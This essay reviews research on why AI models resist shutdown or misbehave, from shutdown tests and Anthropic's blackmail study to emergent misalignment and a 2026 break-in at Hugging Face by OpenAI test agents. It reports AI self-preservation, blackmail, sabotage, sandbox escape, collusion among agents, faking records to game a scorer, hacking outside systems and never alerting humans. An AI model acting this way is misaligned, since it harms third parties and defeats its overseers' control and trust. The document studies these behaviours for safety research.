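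| Trained habit of getting past obstacles | Resistance may continue | Resistance may continue |
| Confusion about priority | Resistance stops | Resistance stops |

### The case for ambiguity

In July 2025 Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda made both changes in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. They built a close copy of Palisade's test and ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro through each version 1,000 times. They measured compliance more strictly than Palisade did, counting the model as compliant only if it requested the next problem immediately, so pausing to save its work counted as a failure.

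Gemini allowed the shutdown 7 per cent of the time when given no instruction about it, and 84 per cent when told to allow it. The researchers then added that this instruction took precedence over all others. They also told Gemini to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes interpreted allowing a shutdown as doing nothing. Compliance reached 100 per cent, and stayed there when they added that a newer model would replace Gemini after the shutdown and that Gemini would be wiped. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time with both versions of the instructions, in 500 runs each.

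In a separate test, the shutdown notice arrived only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time, even with the original, less explicit instructions. This is hard to reconcile with a strong urge to survive, which would still give a model reason to resist after finishing its maths. A weak or rare urge could have gone unnoticed. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3 per cent.

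Gemini's written reasoning also supports the ambiguity explanation. When Gemini was given no instruction about shutdown, its reasoning mentioned the possibility that the notice was part of the challenge in 33 per cent of the runs in which it failed to comply. With the first instruction to allow shutdown, the figure rose to 89 per cent of such runs. One reader found this a strange way to take the instructions. He asked whether you would hide your pen if someone told you to take a maths quiz and to let anyone who wanted the pen have it. One of the researchers thought an escape room was a better comparison. A player who hears that taking the key will end the game early may assume that the real puzzle is how to take it without ending the game.

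Palisade accepted ambiguity as a possible factor but, Live Science reports, said that ambiguity and survival behaviour "can't be the whole explanation". Its own clarified instructions had not eliminated resistance. Google DeepMind's researchers tried Palisade's clarified instructions in their copy of the test and found them less effective than the ones they had written themselves, which they took as further evidence that the behaviour depends on wording. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) reports a very large effect of wording. On a test that covers shutdown avoidance and self-copying, one version of the Qwen3 model showed such behaviour 82 per cent of the time when a short addition to the prompt encouraged it, and 3 per cent of the time when the addition discouraged it.

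Palisade also found that models resisted shutdown more when it told them they would never run again. Chin reports that Palisade called this survival behaviour, but a goal of finishing the task would have the same effect, because a model that will never run again can't finish the task later.

Confusion and a wish to finish the task can both be part of the explanation. Confusion can explain why a model thought it was allowed to interfere, but not why it would want to. Gemini's reasoning suggests a motive, because whenever it failed to comply after the first instruction, it wrote that it had to complete its task or at least save its progress. A critic argued in the comments that the models had seen that avoiding shutdown was useful but cared more about explicit instructions. One of the researchers agreed that they had reasoned this way about the immediate task, and called this "narrow" instrumental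 convergence. He was more worried about a model with a lasting goal of its own, which a sentence in the prompt might not override. The critic thought the distinction made little difference, because a model that concluded anew in every task that it should avoid shutdown would be about as dangerous.

### Newer models and the wish to finish

The tests of 2026 cover many more situations. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took recordings of AI agents doing programming work, cut them off at various points and inserted a request to stop. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models, which were given a way to check that the request came from an authorised operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on one set of tasks, 1.4 per cent on another and 3.6 per cent on the third. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 per cent on all three, while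 Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7 per cent on one. Grok 4.6 never exceeded 0.4 per cent, although the earlier Grok 4 had resisted shutdown most often in Palisade's test.

Some of what looks like resistance is caution about who is asking. Fable 5's rate of resistance on one set of tasks rose from 0 to 23 per cent when the researchers removed its means of checking who was asking. But it stopped for only one of 32 fake shutdown requests that they hid in files and other data it had to read. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually obeyed real requests, stopped for 26. A low rate of resistance isn't always good, because a stranger can easily sabotage a model that obeys every request to shut down.

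Doubt about the sender can't explain every failure, because some models confirmed that a request was genuine and still kept working. Kimi K3 did this in one case, postponing the shutdown because its work was "complete and unsubmitted". Across all three sets of tasks, models resisted least when they were told that the team had cancelled the task. We would expect this if models resist in order to finish the task, since finishing a cancelled task achieves nothing. But the cancellation message didn't mention turning the model off, so it is an imperfect test of resistance to shutdown.

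*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested more directly whether models break rules because doing so is useful. The researchers gave ten models seven office-style tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's credits or disabling shutdown controls. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs. When they could finish the task properly and the shortcut was forbidden, they took it in 4 of 210 runs. When the researchers blocked the proper route, the number rose to 37 of 210.

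In another comparison, the researchers permitted the shortcut and varied only whether it helped. Models took it in about 8 per cent of runs when it was useful and about 0.5 per cent when it wasn't. This is evidence against a mere habit of taking any available shortcut, and for the instrumental explanation. But only two of the tasks involved a shutdown, and in one of them the threat was to a training run that the model had to preserve.

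Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. This doesn't necessarily contradict the comparison with the coffee robot, which becomes more willing to accept a fixed penalty as the coffee becomes more valuable. The proper route was open in these runs, so even a model that cared more about the task didn't need the shortcut. Calling a task critical also may not make a model value it more.

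### When survival and the task come apart

A wish to survive and a wish to finish a task usually lead to the same behaviour, but *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a simulation in which they conflict. Its agents had to fetch treasure from beyond a lethal poison zone. Many models became less willing to go, but GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always kept to the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the model that usually failed to accept a shutdown while working on maths problems until someone told it to allow one. A wish to finish explains its behaviour in both tests, whereas a wish to survive would have made it avoid the poison as well as the shutdown. However, a language model may treat death in a simulation as only part of a game.

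Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested models without giving them an unfinished task. They showed models the test scores of two AI systems and asked whether a company should replace the older one. Each model answered once as the system in use and once as its proposed successor, with the same scores. Of the 23 models, 13 reversed their advice in their own favour more than 40 per cent of the time. The rates ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4.

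This looks more like self-preservation than anything in Palisade's test, because these models had no maths to finish. But they may have been playing the role they were given, just as someone playing a salesman in a role-playing exercise praises whichever product he has to sell. When the researchers described the successor as a fine-tuned version of the current system, two versions of Qwen3 favoured themselves less often. This would fit either a model that cared about its own continuation or one playing a character who did. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) found that adjusting an internal pattern associated with self-preservation could change how models behaved under threat. This suggests that some models have learned such a trait, though it doesn't show how much the trait contributed in Palisade's test.

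Some models also protect other models. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports on a study in which seven models had to assess another AI or manage its files, when doing the job properly would lead to the other AI's shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of an AI it had worked well with in 99.7 per cent of trials. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown 31 per cent of the time when another AI was present and 1 per cent when it was alone. Saving the other AI didn't help with the assigned task, so neither the coffee robot's reasoning nor a simple urge to survive explains this behaviour. Dawn Song, who led the research, said her team didn't know the cause, but the possibilities they listed include role-playing and patterns learned from human writing.

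### What this means for Russell's prediction

The results count against Zador and LeCun's claim that a machine will try to survive only if someone builds that drive into it. Under all four explanations, nobody designed o3 to keep itself running, yet it interfered with its shutdown in most of the first runs.

Support for Russell's own explanation is more limited. His robot cares only about coffee, whereas developers also train language models to follow instructions. An instruction to allow shutdown can therefore work like the penalty that stops the robot from pressing its button, so GPT-5's drop from about 90 per cent to zero fits his reasoning. The finding that models comply once their task is finished also fits it. But a model that was confused about its instructions would behave the same way, and one that imitated a determined character from fiction might too.

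A better test would give one model many goals and the same threat of shutdown. If Russell is right, the model should resist a shutdown that would hinder its goal and accept, or even welcome, one that would help. Biyani and colleagues varied the task, but every task was in programming and every goal came from the model's instructions. They also tested only whether models stopped when asked, so a model that had persuaded its operator never to ask would have passed.

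Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that it points towards self-preservation but has serious limitations. They had little confidence that any of the studies' results would hold outside the laboratory. In Palisade's experiments, a shutdown would only have stopped the models from finishing an easy maths test, and the models could keep working without hurting anyone. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about what a model would do if it could avoid a shutdown only by harming someone.

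## The blackmail test and motives learned from human writing

In June 2025 Anthropic published "Agentic Misalignment", a study in which language models handled a company's email and could protect themselves only by harming someone. They could blackmail the person who was about to replace them.

### A company's email agent

Wolf (2025), in *When AI Agents Turn Rogue*, reports that Anthropic tested 16 leading models in simulated companies, where they could read emails and send messages without asking anyone. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 had the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. The emails showed that Kyle, a fictional employee, was having an affair and was about to wipe the model with the chief executive's approval. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's 2026 follow-up, reports that Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96 per cent of the time.

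Nolan (2025) reported in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* that models turned to blackmail when their goals or their existence were threatened. Resisting each threat would suggest a different motive. The coffee robot would have little reason to resist replacement by a successor with the same goal, because someone would still fetch the coffee. A model that resisted such a replacement would therefore seem to value its own survival. If the company instead abandoned the model's goal but kept the model running, a model that cared only about survival could accept the change, while one that cared about its goal would have a reason to interfere. The scenario with Kyle combines the two threats because the company's new leaders also have different priorities, so blackmail there fits either motive.

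The models' written reasoning about their choice fits the goal better. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the technical version of Anthropic's follow-up, reproduces a typical passage. The model starts from its goal of serving American interests, notes that it can't do so if Kyle wipes it, and concludes that it should use the affair as leverage. It calls this an "ethical gray area" and adds that the stakes are high. Apart from that brief ethical doubt, this is the coffee robot's reasoning, and the passage contains no anger at Kyle and no fear of death.

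### Whether the test invited blackmail

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares studies like this one with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, would one day interpret for other chimpanzees in the jungle. After watching hours of recordings, he realised that Nim's trainers had been prompting the right signs without knowing it. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, think researchers may be prompting AI models in much the same way.

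Critics of the blackmail test point out that, according to Anthropic's own supplementary materials, the scenario closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. They accept that the study proves models can behave unethically, but think it is little evidence of how often models would do so in a less contrived situation. They also note that researchers disagree about whether a model's written reasoning reflects the process that produced its answer, which weakens the evidence from the passage about American interests in the model's reasoning.

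They are right that the situation is rare, since few email agents will ever find both evidence of an affair and an order for their own deletion in the same inbox. But although the scenario closed off other ways of reaching the goal, the model could still accept its replacement. Someone who has tried every honest way to keep his job is also under strong pressure, but most people would still blame him for blackmailing his boss.

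Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. If one model blackmails Kyle almost every time and another never does, the scenario can't be the whole explanation. Familiarity with the test may partly explain the newer results, though. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 on similar scenarios. It didn't do this with Opus 4.5, but that model's training text may have included descriptions of the test.

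Anthropic itself had made part of the critics' point. Heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that Anthropic called the scenarios highly constructed and unlike typical use, but thought it important to test models under stress before businesses use them as agents. FOX 29's *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds* reports that Anthropic also released its methods so that others could replicate and challenge the results.

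Kutasov and colleagues go further, claiming that the blackmail was representative of a much broader failure. Their evidence includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also trained on scenarios similar to the test. It almost stopped blackmailing people but still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations, so the training had left much of the underlying problem in place.

### Anthropic's explanation

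Kutasov and colleagues considered three possible sources of the behaviour. Anthropic might have accidentally rewarded it while training the model in good conduct, or while training it in other skills. Or the training in good conduct might have had a gap, so the model fell back on what it had learned from text before that training began.

They now think the third is largely responsible. Until Claude 4, nearly all of the training in good conduct consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. They suggest that when the model was put in charge of an inbox, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would be likely to do next. The company was blunter in a social media post quoted by Heise, which blamed "internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving".

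In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 had an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. It did so more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, although the rate was still high when the name was Claude. The AI had as much to gain from sabotage under any name, so a purely instrumental account would not predict the difference. The model's behavior must also have depended on what it had learned about the character it was playing.

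Kutasov and colleagues also generated fiction in which an AI behaves admirably, and trained a model on 14 million tokens of it before teaching the model to chat. The stories weren't about blackmail or anything like it, but the model misbehaved significantly less often in the tests. Training on a larger collection, which combined such stories with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

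This is good evidence that training text affects a model's behavior, but weaker evidence that stories about evil machines caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work whatever caused the problem. To find the cause, researchers would have to train models on different amounts of text about bad AI and compare their behavior.

### Raising models on good and bad examples

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with four small language models, each trained from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They trained the first on ordinary text, mostly from the web. For the second, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with unflattering portrayals of other non-human minds. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus many synthetic documents, such as news articles, lectures and science fiction, which made up about one per cent of the total. In one model's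 synthetic documents, AI systems faced important decisions and behaved badly, while in the other's they behaved well, often after considering the bad option.

The researchers then gave each model 4,174 multiple-choice questions about what it would do as an AI assistant. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the assistant's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 tested whether the models applied what they had learned to new situations. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

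| What the model read | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to new situations. Bad examples raised the rate by six percentage points on the matching questions and did not change it on the others.

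Each question had only two answers, so a model guessing at random would have chosen the misaligned one half the time. The model with extra bad examples was therefore close to guessing, which doesn't show a settled preference for power. Filtering helped, but it removed favourable and neutral discussions of AI along with the villains, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to removing the villains.

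The result that fits Anthropic's explanation least well came after Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model initially trained on good examples gave misaligned answers 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on bad examples also gave fewer misaligned answers than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad conduct may be easier to train out of a model that has seen a lot of it. The harm lasted in some other versions of the experiment, where the bad examples came only towards the end of the initial training.

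The researchers trained each model only once, so some smaller differences may be due to chance. They also measured only which answer a model picked, because models this small can't do much with an email account. Still, the experiment suggests that a shortage of good examples matters at least as much as an excess of bad ones. Claude 4 may have blackmailed Kyle partly because its training included almost no examples of an AI discovering a secret in an inbox and leaving it alone.

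### How a narrow lesson spreads

A model can also take on a hostile character from training that has nothing to do with AI. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write insecure code in response to simple requests. It then began to express a desire to harm humans or take over the world, although neither had come up in training. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation. To predict human writing well, a model has to learn to simulate many kinds of people and fictional characters. Developers then train it to play one character, the Assistant. If the training examples show the Assistant secretly putting security holes into the code of someone who trusts it, they fit a malicious character better than a competent and honest one, and the model adjusts the rest of its behaviour to match.

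A variation on the experiment supports this. If the user's request explicitly asks for insecure code, training on the same code doesn't make the model broadly hostile, so the code alone can't be responsible. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying, which teaches the child to be a bully, and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play, which teaches the child to act. Narrow training can also have broad effects that have nothing to do with malice. A model that learned to use archaic names for birds also began to say that the United States had 38 states, as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

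In an OpenAI study, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined what emergent misalignment had changed inside GPT-4o. They broke the model's internal activity into separate patterns, each of which responds to a particular kind of content. One pattern, which they named the "toxic persona", had the most control over the misbehaviour. Strengthening it made the model behave worse, and suppressing it made the model behave better. In ordinary text, the same pattern responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. The hostility seems to have come from villains in the model's training text, and training on insecure code only brought it out.

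Emergent misalignment is closer to malevolence than the blackmail was. The model blackmailed Kyle to get him to stop the deletion, so harm to Kyle was a means to that end. When a model's output expresses a wish to hurt people, and hurting them wouldn't help with any task it was given, the output at least reads as if harm were the goal itself. But text about taking over the world is easy to generate, and a model that generates it may never attempt a takeover.

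Marks and colleagues wrote the start of a thought in which Claude Opus 4 reminded itself not to reveal its secret goal, then let the model finish the sentence. It wrote that the goal was making paperclips. They find it extremely implausible that Anthropic's training in how to behave as an assistant would have encouraged this goal. The paperclip maximizer, from one of the best-known arguments in this debate, began as an illustration of a machine whose motives are nothing like ours, but Claude had apparently learned from human writing that making paperclips was the sort of thing an AI would secretly want.

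### Desperation without a sufferer

People in desperate situations do things they otherwise wouldn't, and a model that has learned to write about such people may have learned this too. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for traces of emotion inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They chose 171 words such as "calm" and "desperate" and had the model write 1,200 very short stories for each. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions, which left a pattern characteristic of that emotion.

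These patterns respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one prompt, a user cheerfully reports that a dose of Tylenol has taken all the pain away. When the researchers changed a single digit, raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, which could be fatal, the pattern for "terrified" became stronger.

The researchers also tested whether the patterns affect what the model chooses. They asked it to choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64 and gave each activity an Elo rating, the score used to rank chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Strengthening the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and strengthening "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen over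 another half the time would be chosen about 77 per cent of the time after the first change and about 15 per cent after the second.

Sofroniew and colleagues report that these patterns also affect how often the model resorts to blackmail. This is hard to reconcile with a purely instrumental account, because the coffee robot's calculation does not include desperation. A defender of that account could answer that such a pattern changes one of the quantities in the calculation, perhaps by making the deletion seem worse or the blackmail less objectionable. That may be so, but then the quantities depend on something the model learned from people.

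The researchers don't claim that Claude feels anything, and they didn't find a mood that persists in the background, as resentment can in a person. The patterns follow whichever emotion is relevant to the current passage, whether it belongs to the user, the Assistant or someone in a story. The model could still portray a grudge, because it can look back over the conversation and work out what a character felt earlier.

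### What each side gains

The evolved-motive argument assumes that an AI will lack dangerous motives unless someone builds them in. Language models undermine this premise because they can acquire something like human motives from what people have written about their wants and fears. Developers chose the text and in that sense may have built the motives in, but none of them chose an attachment to staying switched on or a willingness to blackmail a man over his affair. The cultural version of the argument is weaker still, since training on human writing is a kind of upbringing.

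A sceptic can reply that developers can train away motives a model picked up by accident. The results on blackmail are encouraging. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 for blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, and its misbehaviour rate averaged 22 per cent across the three tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

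In the most efficient examples, a user faced a moral problem and the AI gave thoughtful advice. This dataset worked as well as one 28 times its size in which the AI itself was tempted to misbehave. Apparently, a model that has learned why blackmail is wrong needs fewer examples of refusing it. These results fit LeCun's view that people will notice bad behaviour and correct it. But in its assessment of later cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

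The sceptics' view also gains some support if models do harm by adopting characters from human writing, because hostility may then depend on human-like motives, at least in language models. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment, not from alien drives. They also take the revenge story seriously, which Yudkowsky and Soares reject. A model that draws on human characters might portray the Assistant as resenting its forced labour, and the Assistant might then sabotage its developer. Pinker's claim that malevolence has to be programmed in would need only a small amendment, that a model can also learn it from human writing.

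How much this supports the sceptics depends on whether human writing gave the model a motive for blackmail or failed to give it a strong enough objection. In terms of the coffee robot, the value of the task and the chance of shutdown stay the same when Claude Sonnet 4 plays an AI with another name, but the penalty for doing harm could change, because Anthropic had trained the model to be scrupulous as Claude. On this reading, the model's reason for sabotage or blackmail comes from the goal in its instructions, and its character determines only whether it has scruples. This is much closer to Bostrom's view than to Pinker's.

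The evidence suggests that the model resorted to blackmail because it lacked scruples. The reasons it gave were about its goal, and the training that worked best taught it why such conduct is wrong. Emergent misalignment points the other way, because in that case the model had no goal that harming people would serve. The effect of emotion patterns fits either explanation, since desperation can give a person a motive and can also weaken their scruples.

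The support also applies only to systems that get most of their behaviour from human text. Marks and colleagues point out that networks have learned to play superhuman chess without imitating human games, so goal-directed behaviour does not require a human-like character. They expect that much heavier training by reward could produce more behaviour of this kind in language models, though they found no clear sign of this during 2025. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that good stories would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. In its assessment of the later incidents, Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training tasks that encourage bad conduct.

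### Kindness from the same source

A language model learns about both kindness and revenge from books and websites. The second of Tice's models, which was trained on very little text about AI, chose the misaligned answer well under half the time. Perhaps the rest of human writing had made it more likely to choose the decent answer, though that answer may just have sounded more like an assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the pattern for "loving" became active just before Claude's reply in all twelve emotional situations they tried, from a baby's first steps to a burglary in progress. Marks and colleagues describe research that places the Assistant close to the model's idea of helpful, professional people.

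A machine without evolved aggression would also lack evolved sympathy, but language models may have acquired a version of both from human writing. Hinton wants AI to have something like a maternal instinct, and fiction may be one crude way to provide it. Kutasov and colleagues generated about 12,000 stories in which an AI shows good "mental health", for example by setting boundaries and staying calm in difficult conversations. Adding these to the other training documents reduced blackmail and similar conduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3, although many of the stories described situations as ordinary as an awkward conversation. The researchers don't know whether the focus on mental health mattered or whether any stories about kind machines would have worked as well.

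### Whether a character has motives

Summerfield and colleagues doubt that any of this shows what a model wants. A good actor can play a gangster who breaks his rivals' knees, and nobody concludes that the actor wants to do this or would do it in real life. A language model can play many characters and, in their view, has no single identity behind them. If so, it is unclear what it would mean for the model itself to have a motive.

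Marks and colleagues agree that the Assistant is something like a character in a story. They think it still makes sense to talk about its goals, as readers talk about Hamlet's, because this helps predict what it will do. They are less sure whether anything else in the system has goals. At one extreme, the model could be like an operating system that runs a simulation of the Assistant and has no goals of its own. At the other, it could be an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes.

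One of their experiments suggests that the Assistant's preferences can affect text the model writes outside that role. They wrote a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide Claude's next task. Heads meant an easy problem about dice, and tails meant calculating how to poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete the user's sentence. It gave heads a probability of 88 per cent and tails 1 per cent. Over many such pairs of tasks, the model before its assistant training typically gave each side about 50 per cent. Marks and colleagues don't think that observations like this settle whether the preferences extend beyond the role, and in this case the preference was a decent one.

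The actor comparison is less reassuring than it seems. Summerfield's group and Kutasov's give rather similar accounts of what happened with Kyle, since both suggest that the model was continuing a story. But an actor knows when the play is over, and the gun on stage isn't loaded. A model that mistook a real company's inbox for the start of a thriller would send its threats to a real person. That person would be in the same danger even if the model was only playing a character. The distinction would be useful to the company only if it helped someone predict when the model would slip into the role.

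## The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026

OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. The agents escaped from the test environment, and between 11 and 13 July 2026 they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

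OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. No human had told them to attack anyone outside the test. In its technical report, OpenAI calls their actions an unintended "byproduct" of trying to solve the test.

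### What the investigators could see

OpenAI let in three outside investigators: two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt from the safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at the company and published their findings on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

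No one could read all this in six days, so the investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. OpenAI set the dates the investigators could cover and could remove confidential material from their report. Their agreement also excluded the questions of how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, both of which bear directly on motive.

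### Why the agents cared about the scorer

An ExploitGym task asks an agent to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't allow a break-in. Agents stuck on such tasks pooled their ideas and worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking in. In a summary with the same title as the joint report, Greenblatt (2026) says this took less than four hours.

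The agents already had the flag, but they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them if they had obtained the flag in the wrong way. A stolen answer key would not have solved that problem, so they broke into Hugging Face hoping to find clues about what the scorer checked. This is why METR concluded that the attack was mainly about understanding the scorer. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they had obtained the flag, so they could have passed by submitting the one they had.

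The investigators also had an AI analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. Most gave several reasons for joining.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploration, in case something useful turned up | 44 |
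| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Learning how the scorer worked was the main reason for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or records of other attempts was the main reason for about 30. METR warns that these two reasons are hard to separate, because the records might also reveal how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on the theft of solutions in its report, but in both accounts the agents were trying to pass a test.

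### Hostility, survival and loyalty

METR searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, including deceiving humans, helping other agents and tampering with records. It didn't search specifically for hostility or self-preservation, so the lack of any hatred of Hugging Face in its report is weaker evidence than if METR had looked for hatred and found none. Still, spite isn't among the reasons in the table, and some of the agents' actions are hard to reconcile with it. One agent discovered that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and chose not to on ethical grounds, though it continued with the rest of the attack. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

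The agents' behaviour provides more evidence about survival. Each agent had a limited budget for its run, and some volunteered for experiments that could end the run early. One agent authorised a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", and the volunteer did. Many of the volunteers had already seen a flag they weren't supposed to have, so they expected the scorer to fail them anyway. One still had a very large budget left, but decided: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

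These agents seem to have valued their remaining time mostly for what they could do with it. An agent that valued survival for its own sake would have had a reason to keep running even if it could no longer pass. One agent dropped a risky experiment after estimating that it would help in fewer than 5 per cent of cases and might ruin its chances in more than 20 per cent. The coffee robot makes the same kind of comparison. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, much as Bostrom would expect of a program that cares more about its goal than about any one copy of itself.

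METR searched for loyalty between agents and found a great deal of it. Agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. Some set up scripts to report on the scorer after their runs had ended, when they could no longer benefit from the information. Some recruited other agents for dangerous experiments and pressured them, telling one that its sacrifice "saves hundreds" and asking it to honour its commitment. That agent wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but that fairness required it to go ahead.

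The coffee robot would not do this, because it cares only about its own coffee. According to OpenAI, it trains models to cooperate through an official tool for working with other agents, and the models extended this habit to channels of their own, which training then reinforced. The talk of fairness and promises may also come from human writing, but neither report tests that possibility.

The agents were much less loyal to the people running the test. METR found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none did. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Others raised their concerns on the message board, as if it were the proper authority. But the agents rarely tried to deceive people. The clearest examples were the innocuous descriptions they gave to malicious files or code they submitted to Hugging Face. They put far more effort into faking their own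 records to fool the scorer, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contain small tests of such fakes.

METR found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. These findings count against Fortune's suggestion in July that the agents might not have considered their work cheating. Such concerns only rarely changed what the agents did, though at least one refused to take part. Another asked the message board for permission to email the owner of a dataset, and an agent vetoed the plan as social engineering (manipulating people to get access). The agent that objected went by the same name as the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials.

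### How far to trust written reasoning

A person's account of his own reasons can be mistaken or self-serving, and a model's might be too. An earlier progress report, METR (2025), gives some grounds for trusting a model's account. Automated monitors that could read a model's reasoning were very good at catching deception when the model had to reason to do its task, largely because its reasoning nearly always included its plan for evading them. An attack that took days of planning presumably required a lot of reasoning. The agents also seem to have assumed that the scorer wouldn't read their reasoning. They planned openly to fake their records, and METR found no sign that they doctored the reasoning.

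But written reasoning can show an agent's plan without showing why the goal mattered so much. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded this kind of conduct. One agent that had to recreate a hidden piece of software instead gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. Such cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the research model. An agent with that history might probe other systems out of habit and come up with a purpose along the way. This would fit METR's observation that many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them.

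The analysis may make the agents' motives look better than they were. METR didn't have time to check the classifications in the table carefully, and the model that made them was one of the two that had taken part in the attack. METR found that this model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it described a dishonest submission to Hugging Face without making clear that the submission was malicious.

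OpenAI has evidence that doesn't depend on interpreting the agents' thoughts. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. We would expect this if agents turned to the board because they couldn't pass, whereas a grudge against Hugging Face or a wish for power shouldn't depend on how hard the task was. Part of the difference may be because agents with easier tasks finished sooner and had less time to find the board.

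### Which route to harm

Of the four routes to harm, instrumental reasons best explain the break-in. The agents attacked Hugging Face because they thought it had something that would help them pass. Unlike the coffee robot, they weren't protecting themselves, since nobody at Hugging Face was trying to stop them when they chose their target.

One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and the group kept taking control of more computers. This behaviour alone might suggest a drive to dominate, but the reasons the agent gave for its assignments were about the test. Two-thirds of the agents in the table sought infrastructure or credentials, which fits Bostrom's instrumental goal of acquiring resources.

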